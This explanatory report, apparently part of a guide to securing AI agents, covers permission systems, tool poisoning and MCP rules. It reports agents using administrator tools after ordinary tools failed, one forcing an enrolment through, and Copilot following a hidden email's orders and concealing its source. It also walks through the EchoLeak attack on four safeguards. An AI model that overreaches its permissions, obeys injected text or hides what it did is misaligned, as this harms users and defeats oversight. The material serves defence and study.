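Few products are known to use these designs in full. Li and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that almost none of the published defences were ready for practical use. Narisetty and colleagues' comparison indicates that a firm would have to rewrite its agent to use CaMeL or adopt a new planner to use FIDES. Microsoft has published FIDES's code with a tutorial, so developers can try it.

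Google has put part of the idea into Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, published in December 2025, describes a browsing agent whose planner reads web pages while a separate model checks each action the planner proposes. The checking model sees only a description of the action, so instructions injected into a page can't reach it directly. Its approval is still a judgement, without a guarantee like the one CaMeL's interpreter provides. Google also limits which websites the agent can read from and act on during a task. It named the dual-model pattern and CaMeL among its inspirations.

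## Who decides which permissions a task needs?

Labels and policies only enforce rules that somebody has written. The developer of ordinary software can usually write those rules, because they know what the program will do. But a user describes an agent's task in a sentence, and that user may know nothing about security.

Christodorescu and colleagues contrast agents with Android apps, most of which have a single purpose. An app's developer chooses its permissions, the user sees them, and an analyst can examine the code to check whether the app needs them. An agent has no fixed code to examine. In their example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a website for managing software projects. The agent needs to open that page and write in the comment box, but it needs no other access to the user's account. The user then asks for a summary of the issue. The agent no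 longer needs to write anything, but its prompt now contains text that strangers wrote on the page, so this is a bad time to ask the model what it should be allowed to do. Clearing the prompt would be safe but would discard useful work.

Four parties could write the policy, and each lacks something that another one knows.

| Author | What they know | When they decide | How they tend to err |
|---|---|---|---|
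| Tool developer | What each function does | Before any customer or task exists | Requests or bundles more permissions than the job needs |
| Deployer's administrator | The firm's rules, staff and spending limits | When the firm sets up the agent | Grants enough for everything the role might involve |
| User | What she wants done today | Just before or during the task | Approves without reading or understanding |
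| Another model | The wording of the request and the tools' descriptions | Seconds after the request | Misreads the request, or guesses at needs that only appear later |

### Developers and administrators

Developers can request too many permissions even when they are trying not to. In *Android Permissions Demystified* (2011), Felt, Chin and colleagues analysed 940 Android apps and found that about a third requested permissions they didn't need. They found evidence that developers were trying to follow least privilege but sometimes failed because Android's documentation was poor.

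The tools that agents use can also be over-privileged. One kind of tool is a skill, a package of instructions, often with code, that equips an agent for a particular job. *SkillScope* (2026) reports that 6,590 of 68,312 skills, just under 10%, were over-privileged. An automated checker judged this by looking for actions beyond the user's task, so the rate isn't comparable with the Android rate.

In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) checked the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail. They compared the permissions each connector requested with the smallest set that would support its listed actions, and found six that were too broad. ChatGPT's Gmail connector advertised only reading, but its permissions covered 50 functions, some of which could change or delete email, when 32 would have been enough. Claude's Google Drive connector had an optional permission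 that let it modify and delete files. The companies may have changed these since, but the accounts department shouldn't assume that a connector's default permissions are the ones it needs.

An administrator at the firm knows things no tool developer could, for instance that the firm never pays an invoice without a purchase order. Administrators usually set permissions once for a whole role. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) explains that organisations settled for roles because nobody could reset an employee's permissions before every task. But an agent's task arrives as text, so software could read it and calculate new permissions for each task.

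That removes the clerical work but doesn't settle how to turn a sentence into a list of permissions. For the accounts assistant, an administrator could write templates for the dozen or so tasks that make up most of its work. The maker of a general-purpose assistant can't list its tasks in advance, so the maker has to rely more on the user or a model.

### What people do when the agent asks

Of the four, only the user knows what she meant. The precedent from phones is again discouraging. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha et al., 2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. At that time, Android listed an app's permissions on a screen before installation. In both studies, 17% of participants paid attention to that screen, and only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

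An agent can ask for approval many times a day, whereas a phone asked once per app. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic found users accepted about 93% of permission prompts. This is probably the best recent figure from real use, but it is easy to overinterpret. A high acceptance rate would be sensible if nearly all the requests were reasonable. If 10 in every 1,000 requests are harmful, a user who accepts 930 might have refused all ten or none of them. The firm needs to know how often people accept the harmful ones, and it could find out by giving its own clerk a few test requests.

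Anthropic reduced the number of prompts by having a classifier judge actions in the user's place. The classifier missed about nine (17%) of 52 test actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. It's unclear whether a busy person would do better, because the 93% approval rate doesn't measure how many of these actions a person would catch.

Part of the difficulty is that the questions themselves are hard. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) describes a test of phone-operating agents with 24 permission requests, which three specialists in agent safety judged independently. Any two of them agreed 95.8% of the time on whether to allow a request, but only 75% of the time on how necessary the permission was. They disagreed, for example, on whether looking up a contact requires access to the phone function. A clerk with forty emails to answer cannot be expected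 to judge such cases better than specialists who have time to think.

A user who tires of permission prompts may choose "always allow". *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a user permanently allows a file-search tool while working in a sales folder. She thinks the permission covers only that folder, but it applies to the tool in any folder, so the agent can later search her home directory without asking.

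Two US officials disagreed about human oversight of agents at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026 (MeriTalk, 2026). Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Agriculture Department, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given staff cutbacks and limited contract support. He would rather have agents do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring, and said he wouldn't give an agent his own privileges.

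The Android results support Rojas's position where requests are frequent and similar, because a person who approves everything adds delay but little protection. But restricting privileges still requires somebody at the Agriculture Department to decide what each agent may do. Phogat's position is more convincing for rare decisions with large consequences, such as paying a supplier for the first time, where the person has a reason to look closely.

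### Conseca: a policy from the request alone

If users approve too readily and administrators can't foresee every task, a model could write the policy. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes one such system, Conseca, built at Google. Progent, discussed earlier, also has a model write rules for each task, but Conseca is distinctive in how carefully it limits what that model may read.

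1. The user makes a request.
2. A separate policy model receives the request, the tools' documentation and some trusted context, which the developer has selected because attackers are unlikely to control it.
3. The model writes a rule for each function. The rule states whether the agent may call the function at all, what the arguments must look like, and why.
4. The agent works on the task and may read anything. Before each action, ordinary code checks the action against the rules, and if it refuses, it gives the agent the reason.

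In one example, Alice asks the agent to respond to urgent work emails. The policy forbids deleting email and lets the agent send it only from Alice, only to addresses at her company, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. An expert, or Alice herself, can use the written reasons to check whether the rules make sense. The example also shows how a model can get a rule wrong, because the policy would block an urgent reply with the subject line "Server down".

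Tsai and Bagdasarian tried Conseca on 20 office tasks, five times each. An agent with no policy completed 14.0 tasks on average, and one with Conseca completed 12.0. An agent with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion completed 12.2, and one with a policy that forbade all changes completed none. They then planted an email asking the reader to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. The agent with no policy sometimes forwarded them when the user had only asked it to sort the mail. With Conseca, the agent could forward them only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. This was a small trial of a prototype with one planted email, so it shows that the idea can work but not how well it would resist an attacker who adapts.

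The protection depends on keeping outsiders' text away from the policy model. If an attacker fools that model, the rules will permit the attack, and the code that enforces them will let it through every time. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that trusted text is hard to separate from untrusted text. Even an email address can be long enough to contain an instruction, and their prototype trusts the names of files and folders. In an accounts department, suppliers choose the names of the attachments they send. If the assistant saves an attachment under its original name and the policy model later reads a list of files that includes it, a malicious supplier has written part of that model's input.

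*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) uses timing to enforce the same separation for coding agents. Software sets the maximum permissions for the whole task before any text from the project's files is available. If the agent delegates part of the task to a helper, the helper's permissions must come from within that maximum.

Because of this separation, Conseca's rules, like Progent's first policy, may leave out permissions that the agent needs only after it has read an email. Tsai and Bagdasarian call this a fundamental limitation. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* adds two objections. Conseca depends on the policy model being reliable, and an agent under an attacker's influence could combine several permitted actions into a harmful sequence. Because Conseca checks each action separately, it would allow an agent to send a thousand emails if each one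 were harmless on its own.

### MiniScope: a policy from the agent's plan

MiniScope, a system by Zhu and colleagues, uses a solver rather than the model to calculate which permissions a task needs. It works with OAuth scopes, the named bundles of permissions that services such as Gmail already offer, and treats one scope as broader than another if it allows all the same functions and more. The agent submits a plan listing the calls it intends to make, and the solver finds the set of scopes that covers every call with the lowest total weight, where a scope's weight is the number of functions it allows. Formally, it minimises Σ *c*(*v*)*x*(*v*), where *c*(*v*) is the weight of scope *v*, and *x*(*v*) is 1 if the agent gets that scope and 0 if it doesn't.

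Suppose the firm's finance software offers a scope for reading invoices that covers 6 functions, one for scheduling payments that covers 4, and one for everything that covers 25. If the plan is to list the invoices and pay one, the solver picks the two narrow scopes because together they cover 10 functions rather than 25. MiniScope then asks the user to approve any scope the agent doesn't already hold.

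Language models are worse than the solver at this calculation. When Zhu and colleagues gave the same plans to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the models chose the best set 70% to 83% of the time. Two open models did so 20% to 34% of the time. The three proprietary models mostly erred by granting too much. The solver added only 1% to 6% to the time a task took.

But "best" here means lowest-scoring on MiniScope's measure, which counts functions regardless of what they do. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that a task can have two minimal sets of permissions, neither of which contains the other. For example, the assistant could find out what the firm owes a supplier from the invoice ledger or from the monthly statements that suppliers email. Access to the ledger exposes every supplier's prices, while access to the inbox exposes the assistant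 to text from strangers. Somebody at the firm has to decide which is worse, because counting functions can't settle it.

MiniScope also takes the plan as given, and the model that wrote it may have read an attacker's email. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to reply to an email about next week's event and approves its request for permission to read mail. The email contains an instruction to delete the message after replying, so the agent adds a deletion to its plan. The solver correctly determines that the new plan needs permission to delete and requests it from the user. In this example, the user refuses and the attack fails.

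The solver has found the smallest set of permissions for the attacker's task. Whether the attack succeeds then depends on the user, and Zhu and colleagues assume that users make legitimate decisions. Over three simulated months of Gmail use, MiniScope interrupted the user for between 18% and 60% of requests. The users were simulated too, so the test gives a rough idea of the workload but doesn't show whether real people would notice an unwanted deletion.

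Conseca's rules come from a trusted source but may not fit a task whose details are in an email. MiniScope grants exactly the permissions the plan needs, even if the plan is bad. A firm could combine the two by having the administrator or a policy model set maximum permissions before the agent reads any mail, then using a solver to choose the smallest set the plan needs within that limit.

### Agents that reach for the more powerful tool

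A deployer might leave this decision to the agent, giving it several tools and trusting it to choose the least powerful one that can do the task. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether agents do so in 544 scenarios, each with a task and six simulated tools, any one of which could complete it. Three of the tools had only ordinary privileges, and the other three had more than the task needed, such as an administrator's override that skipped the usual checks.

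The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a second call would have worked. The powerful tools worked on the first call. Yang and colleagues counted a case as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool within five turns without first trying all three ordinary ones.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of cases. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, both small open models, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. GPT-5.2 used powerful tools much more often after ordinary ones failed. It went directly to a powerful tool in 5 cases, but turned to one in 13 cases after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. In another example, a small model tried to enrol a student on a biology course, was told that the service was briefly unavailable, and forced the enrolment through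 with an administrator's tool.

The measure is strict, since an agent has some reason to try something else after two tools fail. The set-up also rewards switching to the powerful tools, because they never fail. But real services do have outages, and none of these cases involved an attacker. An accounts assistant with both a narrow lookup function and full database access might use the database access whenever the lookup timed out.

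Yang and colleagues instructed models to prefer the least privileged tool and to retry at the same level before moving up. This lowered the over-privileged rate, but less so once the ordinary tools started failing, which is when the instructions matter most. General safety training didn't reliably transfer to tool choice. Training two models to refuse harmful requests lowered the over-privileged rate from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and raised it from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other.

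Training on the specific problem worked better. Yang and colleagues showed three small models examples of careful tool choice, then rewarded them for finishing tasks with ordinary tools. The rate at which Qwen3-8B chose unnecessarily powerful tools fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its scores on general tests barely changed. However, the training scenarios followed the same design as the test, and a model that still chooses such tools in 27% of these cases can't be left to set its own limits. A deployer who doesn't want the agent to use a powerful tool, such as the function for editing supplier records, should leave it out.

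### "Summarise unpaid invoices" and "pay what is due"

The clerk might type either of these requests on an ordinary morning, and they need quite different permissions.

| Permission | "Summarise unpaid invoices" | "Pay what is due" |
|---|---|---|
| Read unpaid invoices | Yes | Yes |
| Read purchase orders | No | Yes, to check the amounts |
| Read the accounts inbox | No | Only to look for corrections, before the list of payments is final |
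| Read bank account numbers | No | No, because the payment tool looks them up |
| Schedule payments | No | Only the payments on the list |
| Send email or edit supplier records | No | No |

The assistant can write the summary without reading any new mail. A supplier's text in an invoice record might still distort the summary, but the assistant couldn't pay anyone or send the information out.

"Pay what is due" is harder because the sentence doesn't identify the payments. It is also ambiguous, since "due" could mean today or this week, and might or might not include an invoice that the firm disputes. A policy model would have to guess. An administrator can settle the meaning once, in a template, and the firm can then grant the permission to pay in stages:

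1. The software matches the clerk's request to the template and lets the assistant read invoices and purchase orders.
2. Ordinary code lists the invoices due today or earlier that match a purchase order. Suppose there are six, for a total of £11,400.
3. A separate session with no payment tool reads the inbox for corrections. It can flag an invoice on the list but can't add one. It flags invoice 209, because the packaging supplier has written that invoice 212 replaces it.
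4. The clerk looks at the list, removes 209, and adds 212 after checking it against the order.
5. The software grants one permission for each payment, naming the invoice, the account and the amount.
6. Each permission ends when the assistant uses it. Any that remain expire when the job finishes, or after fifteen minutes.

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues propose authorisation at this level of detail in *PAuth*. They object that OAuth grants use of a whole transfer function when the user's task implies only a particular transfer, such as $100 to Bob. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cautions that dividing a task into such narrow permissions can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may lead to a request for a broader permission than the user intended. In the accounts example, ordinary code and the clerk choose the permissions, so a misled assistant can't broaden them.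 The language model contributes little to the payments and is useful in step 3, where it reads the mail and has no power to pay.

The permissions have to end before the clerk makes her next request. Otherwise, if she asks the assistant to answer supplier emails in the same session, it would read strangers' text while it could still schedule payments. Withdrawing that permission doesn't cancel payments already in the queue, so the clerk needs a separate way to stop them before the money leaves.

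### Temporary permissions and recurring work

Checking every call doesn't ensure that permissions end when they are no longer needed. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each action from maintaining least privilege for as long as a permission lasts. An assistant could pass every check all day while still holding a payment permission it last needed at 9 a.m.

*Lingering Authority* (2026) describes PORTICO, a reference monitor for coding agents that grants and revokes permissions as the work proceeds. If a change to one file requires a change to a second, PORTICO can grant access to the second file for that part of the job and then revoke it. It refuses access to an unrelated notes file, even if it has a plausible name. PORTICO follows a written contract for the task that lists which extra permissions the agent may request, so somebody still has to write that contract.

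MiniScope lets the user allow a scope once, for the session, or always, and permissions granted for the session expire when it ends. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, likewise recommends starting with minimal permissions and requesting more when needed.

All of this assumes somebody is there to answer. If the firm wants the assistant to pay invoices at seven every morning, before the clerk arrives, the assistant needs a standing permission. Even during office hours, six payments a day come to about 1,500 approvals a year, and the Android studies give little reason to expect the clerk to read them all.

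Short-lived permissions also protect less against injected instructions than against stolen credentials. The assistant reads an overnight email at seven, and if it holds its payment permission then, the permission's short lifetime hasn't helped. The firm gains more by separating email reading from payment, as in the staged version above, than by shortening the permission from an hour to ten minutes.

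For recurring work, a reasonable compromise is a standing rule with temporary credentials. The administrator authorises the seven o'clock job, rather than the assistant in general, to pay regular suppliers at accounts that haven't changed, for amounts that match an order, up to a daily total. The software issues new permissions for each run and withdraws them afterwards. All other payments need the clerk's approval. If the rule covers 95% of payments, she has about 75 a year to approve instead of 1,500, and each is unusual enough to be worth checking.

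The standing rule exposes the firm to some loss every day, up to the daily total. The rule can also become outdated as suppliers leave and limits rise, so it should expire every few months unless the administrator renews it. The software can list the suppliers and functions the job has used since the last renewal, so that the administrator can remove the rest.

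## What can suppliers of content and tools be relied on to do?

The seven o'clock job is only as safe as the records it reads and the payment tool it calls. People outside the firm write the emails, host the mailbox, maintain some of the databases and program the connectors. The firm can expect much more from some of these suppliers than from others.

| Supplier | In the accounts department | What it can do | The firm's hold over it |
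|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown author | Anyone who emails the inbox or publishes a web page | Write honestly, or not | None |
| Platform | The mail host, or a website that carries other people's comments | Remove hidden text, identify authors, notice mass mailings | Terms of service, usually written by the platform |
| Data owner | The purchasing department, or a company that sells credit reports | Filter records by who is asking, log who changed them | Management or a contract |
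| Tool provider | The makers of the mail, database and payment connectors | Offer narrow permissions, return well-structured results, announce changes | A contract, or the choice not to install the tool |

### Unknown authors

A deployer can't delegate safety to people it can't identify, and any control that needs the author's cooperation fails against attackers. If an industry code asked everyone to keep instructions for AI systems out of their emails and web pages, honest authors might comply, but attackers would not. Labels would not help either, because attackers would mark their mail "contains no instructions" if assistants trusted that label.

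To find out what people are trying to do with injected instructions, Google searched the public web for them and published the results in April 2026 as *AI threats in the wild*. It used Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages each. A program first picked out pages containing typical phrases, such as "if you are an AI". Google's Gemini model then classified the text by its purpose and by whether it looked out of place on the page, and people checked the results. The later steps were necessary because most matches in a simple search were harmless, including many articles and research papers about prompt injection.

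Some of the remaining injections were pranks. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* mentions one that told AI systems to "Tweet like a bird". Other site owners wanted AI summaries to include useful context or promote their business over competitors. Some wanted to keep agents away, and one tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a few attempts to steal data, and several pages with commands to delete the files on the reader's computer. Most of these looked like experiments or pranks by individuals, and Google saw few of the advanced techniques that researchers had already published.

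Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for differences in snapshot size, which could account for some of the rise.

The scan left out most social media, and a web archive contains no private email, the accounts department's main concern. Searching for known phrases also finds mostly careless attackers. The texts that got past detectors in the tests by Nasr and colleagues read like routine office notices, and Google's first step would probably have missed many of them. The study is good evidence that strangers plant instructions for agents to find, but it doesn't show how often the instructions work. Google expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication.

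### What a signature proves

If the firm can't rely on unknown authors, it can try to identify more of them. Email already has a common method for this, DomainKeys Identified Mail. The sending organisation's mail server computes a short digest of the message and signs it with a private key. The receiving server looks up the matching public key under the sender's internet domain and checks the signature. If the check succeeds, the message came from a server that holds that domain's key, and nobody has altered the signed parts since.

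That doesn't make the message safe to obey. The attacker in the accounts fraud could register a domain that differs from the packaging supplier's by one letter and sign every email correctly, so the software has to compare the signed domain with the one on the supplier's record. Even a message from the right domain may come from a hacked mailbox or a mistaken employee. And the supplier has authority over only some matters. It can tell the firm that invoice 212 replaces invoice 209, but it can't excuse the firm's assistant from getting the clerk's approval.

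A website could sign everything it serves, including strangers' comments, but the signature would prove which site sent the comments and not who wrote them.

Signatures on software have similar limits. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes programs that identify themselves by pointing to a document on their maker's website. The document proves only that the maker controls the website, so a malicious program on the user's computer can point to the same document, and the approval screen will show the legitimate maker's name.

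A signature is still useful because it lets the firm give different senders different permissions, as in David C's rule. The firm can also refuse an unsigned message from an address whose mail is normally signed.

### Platforms that carry other people's text

In the accounts fraud, the connector returned the white paragraph as ordinary text. The mail host could have prevented this because it has the original formatting. It can compare the full text with what a person would see on the screen, and remove or flag anything hidden. This filtering needs some care, since many newsletters include hidden preview lines for legitimate reasons. The attacker can respond by making the instructions visible, perhaps in a long footer. The clerk then has a chance to notice them, but only if she opens the email.

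Websites faced a similar problem, cross-site scripting, long before language models. An attacker posts program code where a site expects a comment, and other visitors' browsers run it. A site can prevent this by converting the characters that mark code, so the browser displays them as text. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba et al., 2026) compares prompt injection to this attack but lists malicious instructions in natural language as an unresolved challenge. No special characters distinguish such an instruction from any other sentence, so a platform can't prevent prompt injection by converting characters.

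A platform can keep each person's words separate when it sends content to an agent. On a software issue page, for example, the project's owner may have written the description and strangers the comments. Sending the whole page as one block loses this distinction. If the platform sends each comment in its own field, with the account that wrote it, the deployer can limit what a stranger's comment may influence.

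A platform can also detect patterns across its customers. If a criminal sends one email to each of many firms, a mail host that serves them can detect the repetition and block the remaining emails. The sender can make this harder by varying the wording, so a firm can't rely on it.

Some large platforms that host content also supply the assistant, and they don't claim that their screening is complete. Google, for example, hosts email and documents in Workspace and offers its Gemini assistant there. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection isn't the kind of problem you "solve" and move on from.

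The Frontier Model Forum suggests that websites where agents act, such as online shops, may also be able to detect the scope of an agent's authority. A shop that knew an agent's spending limit could refuse an order above that limit, even if injected text had caused the agent to place it.

### Data owners and filtering by the requester's rights

An internal department or a contracted supplier knows its own records, and it can learn who is asking for them. Suppose a trainee asks the assistant what the firm pays for packaging, which she isn't allowed to know. In a careless design, the software gives the model all the supplier contracts and tells it to reveal only what the trainee may see. A safer design filters the records first:

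1. The assistant's request to the database carries the trainee's identity as well as its own.
2. The database looks up which records both of them may read.
3. It runs the search on those records only.
4. The model receives the results, which don't include the packaging contract.

The model can't reveal a price it never received, whether the request comes from the trainee or a malicious email. With document search, the firm has to check that the filter is up to date, because search software often keeps its own copy of the documents and their permissions. If that copy is refreshed only every night, someone who loses access at noon can still find the documents that afternoon.

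The data owner should also filter the fields within a record, as in the supplier lookup that returns only part of an account number. Singh and colleagues describe "excessive data exposure", in which a web service sends more information than the application needs. A person may never notice the extra information because the screen shows only part of the response, but a model receives all of it.

None of this protects against text that the requester is allowed to read. The clerk is allowed to read every delivery note, including one in which an outsider has typed instructions for the assistant. The data owner can help by recording who last changed each value and when. Without this record, the policy program can't apply the 30-day limit in the firm's rule about recently changed account numbers.

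The owner may also be the only party that knows which fields outsiders can fill in. If suppliers can edit their own contact details through a website, those details are untrusted input, even though they are stored in the firm's database with values that staff have checked. A firm that buys credit reports can't tell which parts came from public registers and which came from the subject of the report, unless the seller marks them.

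### Tool poisoning

Tool descriptions enter the prompt before the agent reads any email. The model needs them to decide when to use each tool, and the tool provider usually writes them. In tool poisoning, a malicious provider, or someone who has tampered with the tool, puts instructions for the model in the description.

Suppose the firm adds a free currency converter to the accounts assistant. The converter's description is in the same prompt as the payment tool's, so a malicious description could influence how the model uses the payment tool. This could happen even if the converter has no access to the bank or the mailbox and the model never calls it. The description is also in the prompt in every session.

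The accounts policy would still hold, because the program that enforces it takes account numbers and amounts from the firm's database. Systems in which a model writes the rules are more exposed. Progent and Conseca keep outsiders' emails away from the rule-writing model, but both let it read the tools' descriptions. If an attacker plants text in a description, that text reaches the model that decides what to allow.

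A tool's results can also cause harm. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a compromised tool can run malicious code and inject instructions, because its output goes directly into the model's context. An uncompromised tool can deliver an attack too, as the mail connector did when it passed on the white paragraph.

A malicious tool might also receive calls meant for a legitimate one if the two share a name. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires a tool's name to be unique only within its own server, so two servers might each offer a tool called `search`. The software should tell them apart by adding an identifier for the server, but not the name the server gives itself, since another server may use the same one.

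### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the closest thing to a common set of rules for tool providers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that developers download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month. The latest version of the protocol is dated 28 July 2026. Under MCP, the tool provider runs a server, and the deployer's software contains a client that connects to it. In the protocol, "must" marks a requirement, while "should" allows exceptions for a good reason.

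| Subject | Server | Client |
|---|---|---|
| Access tokens, if used | Must accept only tokens issued for that server, and must not pass them on | Must specify which server each token is for |
| Scopes | Should state which scopes a request needs | Should request only what it needs |
| Tool calls | Must validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs | Should show the user the inputs, ask before sensitive operations and keep a log |
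| Tool descriptions | Should announce changes to the tool list, if it offers such announcements | Must distrust annotations unless the server is trusted |

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional. When a remote server uses it, the rules follow OAuth. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that the July version refined these rules without adding fundamentally new ideas.

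The ban on passing tokens along matters when a connector sends requests to another service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the server to use a separate token for that service and to make sure no data goes to unauthorised parties. The database connector could meet the first requirement with a single token that covers the whole firm. A separate database token for each user is safer, because with a shared token the database couldn't distinguish the trainee from the clerk, and the connector would have to do the filtering.

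The client starts with few scopes and adds more as the assistant needs them. Suppose the assistant connects with permission to read invoices and then tries to schedule a payment. The server refuses the call and specifies the scope it requires. The client then requests a new token that covers both the old scope and the new one, normally after asking the user. Keeping the old scopes avoids repeated approvals, but permissions build up during the day. The protocol's security guidance recommends that servers also accept tokens with fewer scopes, so the firm's software could go back to a read-only token after each payment.

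If the server doesn't specify which scopes it needs, the client requests every scope the server lists. That list should contain only what basic use requires, and the guidance lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. When a provider makes that mistake, a client that follows the rules will request every possible scope. According to the guidance, the client requests the full list because a general-purpose client doesn't know enough to choose, and the login service and the user can decide instead. But the Android studies suggest that many users won't read the list, so the administrator should set the scopes for the accounts assistant in advance.

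Annotations are labels that describe a tool's behaviour, for example whether it only reads data. In a blog post of March 2026, the Model Context Protocol's maintainers stress that every annotation is a hint and is not guaranteed to be accurate. By default, a client should assume that an unlabelled tool can change and destroy data, but a malicious provider can label such a tool as read-only. The firm can safely add a check because of an annotation, but it should remove one because of an annotation only if it trusts the provider.

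*Tools* has a rule about distrusting annotations but no equivalent for the free-text description, where a poisoned tool would normally carry its instructions. A careful deployer will apply the rule to both.

The requirement to sanitise outputs is also hard to interpret for a mail connector. The connector can remove hidden text and stray formatting, but it can't remove every sentence that might influence a model without removing the email itself. It would help more to return separate fields for the authenticated sender, the visible text and any hidden text. The Model Context Protocol supports structured results and lets the client check that each one matches the declared format. Its standard labels for content cover the intended audience, priority and when the content last changed, but not who wrote it. Whether to add more labels for tool responses is still undecided.

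A server may give the model a short code for something it has stored, such as a batch of draft payments, so that the model can refer to it later. For servers that users log in to, *Tools* describes such a code as "a name, not a capability" and advises the server to check on every call that the caller has a right to that batch. Without this check, another customer who guessed or stole the code could use it to get at the batch.

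Nobody makes providers follow these rules. The Frontier Model Forum observes that the protocol's controls depend on how carefully each developer implements them. The firm therefore has to find out which rules a particular connector follows.

### Vetted directories and pinned versions

Some AI developers maintain directories of tools they have checked, but also let customers add others. The Frontier Model Forum suggests testing a tool from outside the directory in a sandbox before giving it real data. A directory can save the accounts department from investigating every provider itself, and if the directory's operator finds a malicious tool, it can remove it for everyone.

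A review covers only what the reviewers checked for at the time. A tool can be free of malicious code and still request more access than the firm needs, as Zhu and colleagues found with connectors for ChatGPT and Claude. A sandbox test can also miss a tool that misbehaves only after it detects real customers.

Providers can change a tool after the review. The protocol allows a server's tool list to change over time, and although servers that offer change notices should send them, a malicious provider has no reason to comply. The firm's software can detect changes itself by pinning the approved version. When an administrator approves a tool, the software computes a hash of its name, description and arguments. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the text changes. The software recomputes the hash at the start of each session and, if it differs, blocks the tool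 until the administrator has read the new text.

If the tool runs on the firm's computers, the firm can pin the program as well as its description. It should still put the program in a sandbox, because otherwise the program runs with the same privileges as the software that starts it. If the tool runs on the provider's computers, a pinned description doesn't stop the provider from changing the code behind it. Pinning also delays security fixes, so somebody has to review updates promptly.

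The administrator should also control which tools the clerk can connect. A Model Context Protocol extension for enterprises, now stable, lets an organisation provide access to chosen servers through its central login system. The clerk then gets the approved tools when she first logs in, without authorising each one. She no longer has to make decisions she is poorly placed to make, but if the administrator grants too much access, everyone in the department gets it.

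### What the firm can't do for itself

Any email may come from an attacker, so the firm has to design its own limits on the assumption that some of the text is hostile. But the other suppliers' controls still matter, because the firm can't replace them all. Once the connector has reduced an email to plain text, the firm's software can't tell which paragraph was written in white. If the database provider offers only one credential for reading and writing, the firm can put a policy program in front of it, but anyone who steals the credential can still edit the records. The firm also can't see what arrived in other firms' inboxes.

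The firm can test some of these controls before it relies on them. It can email itself a message with a hidden paragraph and check what the connector returns. It can try to edit a supplier record with the read-only credential, and search for a confidential contract from the trainee's account. It should repeat these tests when a supplier announces a new version.

The organization deploying the agent can't test how the mail host screens other customers' mail, or whether the provider of a remote tool changed the tool's code overnight. For these, it depends on what the supplier tells it and on the supplier's contractual duties, which a later section covers. It can still plan for a supplier to fail. For example, if a connector stops identifying senders, the software should treat all the mail it returns as coming from strangers and leave the day's payments for the clerk.

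## Whose missing control let known attacks succeed?

The accounts fraud is an invented example, but researchers have carried out similar attacks on real products, and in at least one case an intruder seems to have done so. Published reports of these attacks usually record where the hostile text came in and what permissions the agent had, which is enough to work out which control was missing and who could have supplied it.

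### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using material from their mailboxes, files and chats, and it can read whatever the employee can read. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could make Copilot leak this material by sending a single email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the email got past four of Microsoft's safeguards.

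1. The email addresses its instructions to the human recipient and never mentions AI, so Microsoft's injection classifier lets it through.
2. Some time later, the employee asks Copilot an ordinary question. The email covers many likely topics, such as taking leave, so Copilot retrieves it along with the firm's own documents.
3. Copilot follows the email's instructions and writes the most sensitive information it can find into the web address of an image. A filter is supposed to remove outside addresses from its answers, but doesn't recognise the format of this one.
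4. The employee's browser tries to load the image. It accepts images only from approved sites, but one of these is a Microsoft Teams service that fetches other addresses on request. The service contacts the attacker's server, and the secret travels with the request.

The fourth safeguard was Copilot's habit of citing its sources. The email told it not to mention the email, and it obeyed.

Copilot had no tool for sending messages, and the employee didn't click on anything. The leak happened because the program that displayed Copilot's answer also loaded the image in it. A policy that checked only tool calls would not have stopped it. The Teams service was also a confused deputy, because the browser trusted it and the attacker was able to exploit that trust.

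The EchoLeak attack was a demonstration. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and that the details became public in June. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers didn't need to do anything (SC Media, *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*).

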